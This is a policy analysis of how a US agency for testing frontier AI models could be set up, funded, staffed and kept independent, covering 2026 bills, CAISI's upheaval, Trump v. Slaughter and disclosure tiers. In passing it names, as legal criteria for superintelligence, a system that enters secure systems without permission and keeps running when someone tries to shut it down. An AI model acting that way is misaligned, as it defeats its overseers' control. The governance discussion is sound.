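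The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. It would also ban the release of superintelligence. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secure systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Current models can already do the first two to some extent, so a court might have to decide how capable a system must be to meet the criteria. The pause would give developers a strong reason to want an agency quickly, but opponents of AI could prolong the pause by blocking the agency.

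Other Democrats have narrower plans. Senator Mark Warner proposes a testing process led by NIST, and Representative Ted Lieu would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

The White House has kept testing voluntary. The White House Accord, the companies' September safety pact, gives nobody the legal power to stop a release. On 4 October the president announced the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the Force and used to chair the SEC, which supervises FINRA. Bessent helped to develop the plan for an AI body under the SEC. Both men know the FINRA model and are therefore well placed to promote it, though neither has publicly committed the Force to it.

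Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. They would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. To override a Trump veto with every member voting, they would need 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Any law that creates an agency with power over releases will therefore probably need his consent or substantial Republican support.

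The current bills will expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work from them.

| Plan | Who tests | Who can stop a release | If a review runs late |
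|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's aviation-style agency | A federal agency or authorised private bodies | The government | Not specified |
| Hassabis' standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model must pass to enter the US market | Not specified |
| Google's FARO | Private auditors, who first check procedures | Not specified | Not specified; audits are annual |
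| Thomas's SRO | The SRO's staff | The SRO, through its tests; the supervisor after release | Not specified |
| OpenAI's stronger CAISI | CAISI | Only the developer | The developer may release without penalty |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | The government, until the developer carries out the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release can go ahead unless a judge halts it |
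| Public-interest institutes | Universities and non-profits | Nobody | Release goes ahead |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, with independent auditors | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Release can go ahead without an emergency order |
| Sanders-Casar bill | A future federal agency | The law itself, through a ban and a pause | The pause lasts until the agency exists |

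## How could it be funded, staffed and kept independent?

In 2026 CAISI, the American testing centre, lost much of its independence without any change in the law. In April the government hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but lost it within four days. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director, according to ABC News.

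The centre's work also became harder to see. Transformer reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In early August it finalized the voluntary cyber tests that the June executive order had called for. The official who announced this gave no details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

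The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the developers had to release results or name the participants. Sam Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra, and called the process "productive".

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, gives poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the official reason. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

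Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's decisions or soften its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps more money. Britain's experience gives the second view some support. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer thinks the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart.

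The American record is less encouraging. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre around April. If they accepted, their involvement did not prevent the ban on publishing, and the centre still had little say when the administration blocked Anthropic's models. Its yearly appropriation stayed at $10 million. Access to the White House may help an office that can still publish its findings, but the centre was not able to publish its own.

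### What did the Supreme Court decide in *Trump v. Slaughter*?

Congress has traditionally protected regulators by giving them fixed terms and forbidding the president to fire them without good cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the restriction on firing was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. By law, the president could remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". President Trump had fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these, telling her instead that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

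Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the whole executive power to one president. Officials use that power on the president's behalf because he cannot carry out the laws alone, and Roberts argued that voters can hold the president responsible for what officials do only if he can remove them. The FTC writes binding rules, investigates companies, judges cases against them and sues for penalties, all of which Roberts considered executive work. The Court also overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect FTC commissioners from removal.

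Similar protections cover officials at more than two dozen other agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner* (2026). In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the ruling would upset bodies, such as the SEC, that Congress created to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise. Roberts replied that shielding an agency from the president does not shield it from politics, because Congress tends to gain the influence that the president loses.

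The Court left some questions open:

- **The Federal Reserve.** The central bank may have a special status because of its historical roots. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that in a separate case, the justices voted 5–4 to let Lisa Cook, one of its governors, stay in her job while her lawsuit continues.
- **Specialist courts.** The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court.
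- **Bodies without executive power.** An office that only investigates and informs, to help Congress make laws, may fall outside the rule.

The ruling came more than two months after Burns's removal, so it matters more for any new agency. Congress probably cannot give one body both power over developers and a head the president cannot fire at will. An agency that could block a model, fine a developer or write binding rules would be doing the same kinds of work as the FTC, so the president could fire its head at any time. The head of a body that only tested models and reported to Congress might still be protected, but that body would have to leave orders and lawsuits to someone else.

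Congress could instead have one office investigate AI systems and another act on the findings. The closest existing example of an investigator the president cannot fire is the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A similar office could test models and publish its findings, and the Commerce Department would decide whether to act. The president could still ignore a finding but could not fire the person who made it. If a developer refused access to a model, the office might have to rely on congressional subpoenas. No court has considered such an arrangement for AI.

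### Which protections remain?

Under Thomas's proposal, a self-regulatory organisation would get its independence from its private board. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them, so a new president could not replace them.

That protection may be weaker than it looks. Congress set up the board that oversees company auditors as a private non-profit, but the SEC appointed its members, and both sides in a 2010 Supreme Court case agreed that it counted as part of the government. An AI board chosen by officials could be treated the same way. Thomas reduces the risk by having sitting governors approve new ones, but someone would still have to choose the first group. He suggests naming them in the law or using a committee that includes political representatives.

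The president would also control the supervisor, which would approve the organisation's rules and budget and could veto new governors. Thomas would limit the supervisor's edits to listed subjects, require it to give reasons and let courts settle disputes. A hostile supervisor could still delay the budget while a case was in court.

Staggered terms do less to protect a government board's independence, because a president can now remove members before their terms end. The terms remain lawful and would still make a difference under a president who left the board alone. If the law required it, the Senate would also have to confirm permanent replacements.

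Duties to publish are a stronger protection, because *Slaughter* concerned who may be fired, not what the law can require an agency to do. Officials easily silenced CAISI because no law defined its responsibilities. Congress could require the agency to publish a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date, and to notify congressional committees within seven days of any order to withhold one. The deadlines would bind each new director, and a court could enforce them. Congress did not ask until August why CAISI's reports had stopped in June. Under a seven-day rule, it would have known by early July at the latest.

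A director chosen for loyalty could meet the deadline with a weakened summary, so the law should let the technical staff sign the findings and attach any dissent. But their jobs may now be less secure. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. She noted that the Court made no exception for the civil service rules that protect many of those employees from arbitrary dismissal.

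### Should Congress, developers or computing companies pay?

Money is another way to control an agency, and each source gives someone different the power to withhold it.

| Source | Who could squeeze the agency | Does income grow with the work? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Congress and the president | Only if Congress votes for it | Slow and unstable |
| Fees from developers | A few large companies | Yes, if each review has a fee | Each payer matters too much |
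| Levy on compute | Large computing companies, by lobbying over the rate | Roughly, if AI use and AI reviews grow together | Hard to measure when a company uses its own chips |

Funding the agency through congressional appropriations keeps it free of industry money, but Congress has trouble appropriating much. Transformer reports that some lawmakers wanted the AI Security and Innovation Act to bring CAISI's funding closer to the $100 million in a separate draft bill. They couldn't because a procedural rule capped the bill at $20 million, the ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee.

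Fees would let the agency's budget rise and fall with the number of reviews, as Khan recommends. Fees have partly funded the Food and Drug Administration since 1992. Drug companies pay when they apply for approval, and the FDA aims to finish its reviews within agreed times. An AI agency would have far fewer companies to charge. If it had five developers and one stopped paying, it could lose a fifth of its income.

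Thomas prefers a levy on compute providers, who would pass the cost on to all their customers, including those running foreign or open-weight models on American machines. No single developer would supply enough of the money to threaten the agency. The law would set minimum and maximum rates as a percentage of spending on compute.

An illustrative budget shows the sums involved. Thomas puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. An agency with 200 technical staff at that price would need $200 million a year for pay alone, or 20 times the $10 million that Congress gives CAISSI. It could raise the money in any of these ways:

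- Congress could appropriate it, at ten times the ceiling that limited the House bill.
- Five developers could each pay $40 million a year.
- Developers could pay $5 million for each of 40 reviews.
- A levy could take about 0.03% of large companies' spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times, and 0.03% of that is about $218 million.

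The levy looks tiny against capital spending, which is only a stand-in for spending on compute because it also includes land, buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. A real levy would have to define compute and put a price on the chips that Google or Meta uses for its own models, which nobody buys or rents. A national register of chip sales would help.

A minimum percentage would not protect the agency from a slump in spending either. If the law set the minimum at 0.02% and spending fell by half, the agency could receive as little as $72.5 million. It would need a reserve or a minimum set in dollars.

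The levy is still the best way to pay for routine testing, because it can grow with the industry and no company can stop paying to punish the agency for a finding. But the levy is industry money, and Nguyen and colleagues want only money from outside the industry to pay for deciding what "safe" means. That work needs far fewer people than testing, so a modest appropriation could cover it.

### Does industry money repeat the mistake of credit ratings?

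The comparison Nguyen and colleagues draw with credit-rating agencies is a serious warning. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's, one of those agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

The comparison with credit rating agencies fits private evaluators much better than it fits a public agency. The bank that sold a security chose and paid the agency that rated it, and could take its next deal to a rival if it disliked the result. A developer that hires a private evaluator can also switch to a rival. It could not do so if it had to pay a single public agency, and under a compute levy no single review would affect the agency's income.

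An industry-funded regulator falls in between, since members could not leave but would help to choose its board. FINRA limits the industry's influence by having more public governors than industry ones. Nguyen and colleagues report concern that even this safeguard can fail over time, as the public governors' conflicts of interest change and the board's priorities shift with them.

Besides the problem of who paid for the ratings, the credit rating agencies relied on models that badly underestimated how many homeowners would default if house prices fell across the country. An AI agency whose funding created no conflicts of interest would still get wrong answers if its tests were faulty.

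Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement on money and model access, which would also cover models that companies use only internally. Developers now usually grant access one release at a time, so a company can respond to a harsh report by offering less access next time. Under a combined agreement, it would have to break a public promise to do so.

But a company could then withdraw its funding and its access at the same time. In the example with five equal payers, a developer that walked out would cost the agency $40 million a year just as the agency lost access to that developer's models. Requiring each company to deposit a year's payment in advance would reduce the financial harm. A combined agreement is a sensible stopgap while testing is voluntary, but a compulsory levy and a legal right of access would be safer, and keeping them separate would prevent a dispute over one from endangering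 the other.

### Can a public agency hire the people it needs?

Thomas thinks Congress would never let civil servants earn $1 million, and he sees this as an argument for a private regulator. The main federal pay scale stops at just under $200,000. But paying 200 people that maximum would cost about $40 million, four times what Congress gives CAISI, so the centre's budget would limit its growth long before the pay scale did.

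Britain's experience suggests that $1 million is more than most testers require. UK AISI's whole budget, which also covers computing and other employees, is about $890,000 or less for each of its technical staff. In 2025 it advertised research jobs at up to £145,000, or about $195,000. It has still hired senior people from the leading companies, including Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and became its chief scientist. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

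The comparison has limits, since AI engineers usually earn less in London than in San Francisco. But CAISI has also attracted strong candidates, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. Higher pay for a few posts might be enough. If 30 specialists earned $1 million and the other 170 staff earned $200,000, the total would be $64 million, less than a third of the $200 million it would cost to pay everyone $1 million.

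Job security could matter to candidates as much as pay. Burns gave up shares in one of the world's most valuable AI companies for a job that lasted four days, which may deter others. Transformer suggests that writing the centre's duties into law would make it more stable and help it recruit.

An agency could also borrow staff. Thomas proposes that companies lend engineers to the committees that draft the rules, while Nguyen and colleagues propose that borrowed engineers build shared testing tools. Building tools is safer because other engineers can inspect the code, whereas it is hard to tell whether a borrowed engineer has influenced a rule in their employer's favour. Borrowed staff should not test their employer's models or see a rival's unreleased ones. Universities and non-profits can already lend employees to federal agencies under a 1970 law.

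Permanent staff will often come from the companies too, so the agency needs conflict-of-interest rules. Staff should sell their shares in AI developers and stay out of reviews of a former employer's models for a year or two. A large agency could easily cover for the people excluded. If 80 of its 200 testers had come in equal numbers from five developers, the rule would exclude 16 testers, or 8%, from any one company's reviews. In an office as small as CAISSI, it might exclude the only specialist in a subject.

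Staff leaving for the industry are a harder problem, because a tester who hopes to work for a developer may go easy on it. Anyone negotiating a job with a developer should immediately stop reviewing that company and its rivals. It is also reasonable to bar staff for a short time from joining a company they have just reviewed, like the one-year limit for senior bank examiners. A much longer ban would discourage many of the people the agency most needs from working there.

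Nguyen and colleagues propose making evaluation a career in its own right. They suggest scholarships for students who agree to work for the government afterwards. Intelligence agencies already use such scholarships to compete with private employers. Thomas proposes licensing the company safety officers who sign off on evaluations. Officers could lose their licence for approving a false report, but could otherwise take it to another employer. Both ideas would take years to produce many qualified people, so the agency would still have to recruit its first staff mainly from companies, universities and existing testing groups.

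### What should the agency publish?

Some test results would help an attacker, and others would reveal a company's secrets. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose three tiers of disclosure. They want the tiers fixed from the first day, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. The table applies the tiers to Heron 3, the invented model from the register example.

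| Who receives it | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The version tested, a rating for each type of danger, the number of attempts and successes, and what the testers did not try |
| The developer | Full logs of the tests, and the method that got past the safeguards |
| Officials with security clearances | Answers to classified weapons questions, and details of unpatched flaws the model found in real systems |

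The August framework has no public tier. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an opinion article, cites an Axios report that the government would not disclose which companies the framework covers, how it judges their models or which "trusted partners" get early access. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether the testers are competent. They may suspect a political favour when a model passes, or a grudge when the government restricts one, as it did with Anthropic's. The article says officials should withhold details that would help an attacker but have no reason to hide basic definitions and criteria.

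That is right about the definitions. The agency can publish its criteria, meaning the abilities it tests and the score that counts as dangerous, and still keep its held-out tasks secret.

Hiding the test methods is riskier. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to test AI agents, told the Associated Press that earlier tests checked only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent could make a huge mistake along the way and still pass unless the testers looked at every step. Nobody outside the government can tell whether its tests have the same flaw.

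The strongest argument for secrecy is that testing is voluntary, so a developer that expects an embarrassing public rating may not submit its model. The agency could publish which major models it had and had not tested, so customers could see which developers stayed away. This might persuade a company that sells to banks or hospitals to submit its models, but a company that cares less about its reputation could ignore it.

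Classification can also hide failures that have nothing to do with national security. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, warns that treating AI safety as a security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Officials should have to give a written reason for each detail they classify, and review the decision after a year or once the flaw is fixed. Congressional staff with the right clearances should be able to read all three tiers, so that someone the president cannot fire can compare the public rating with the full results.
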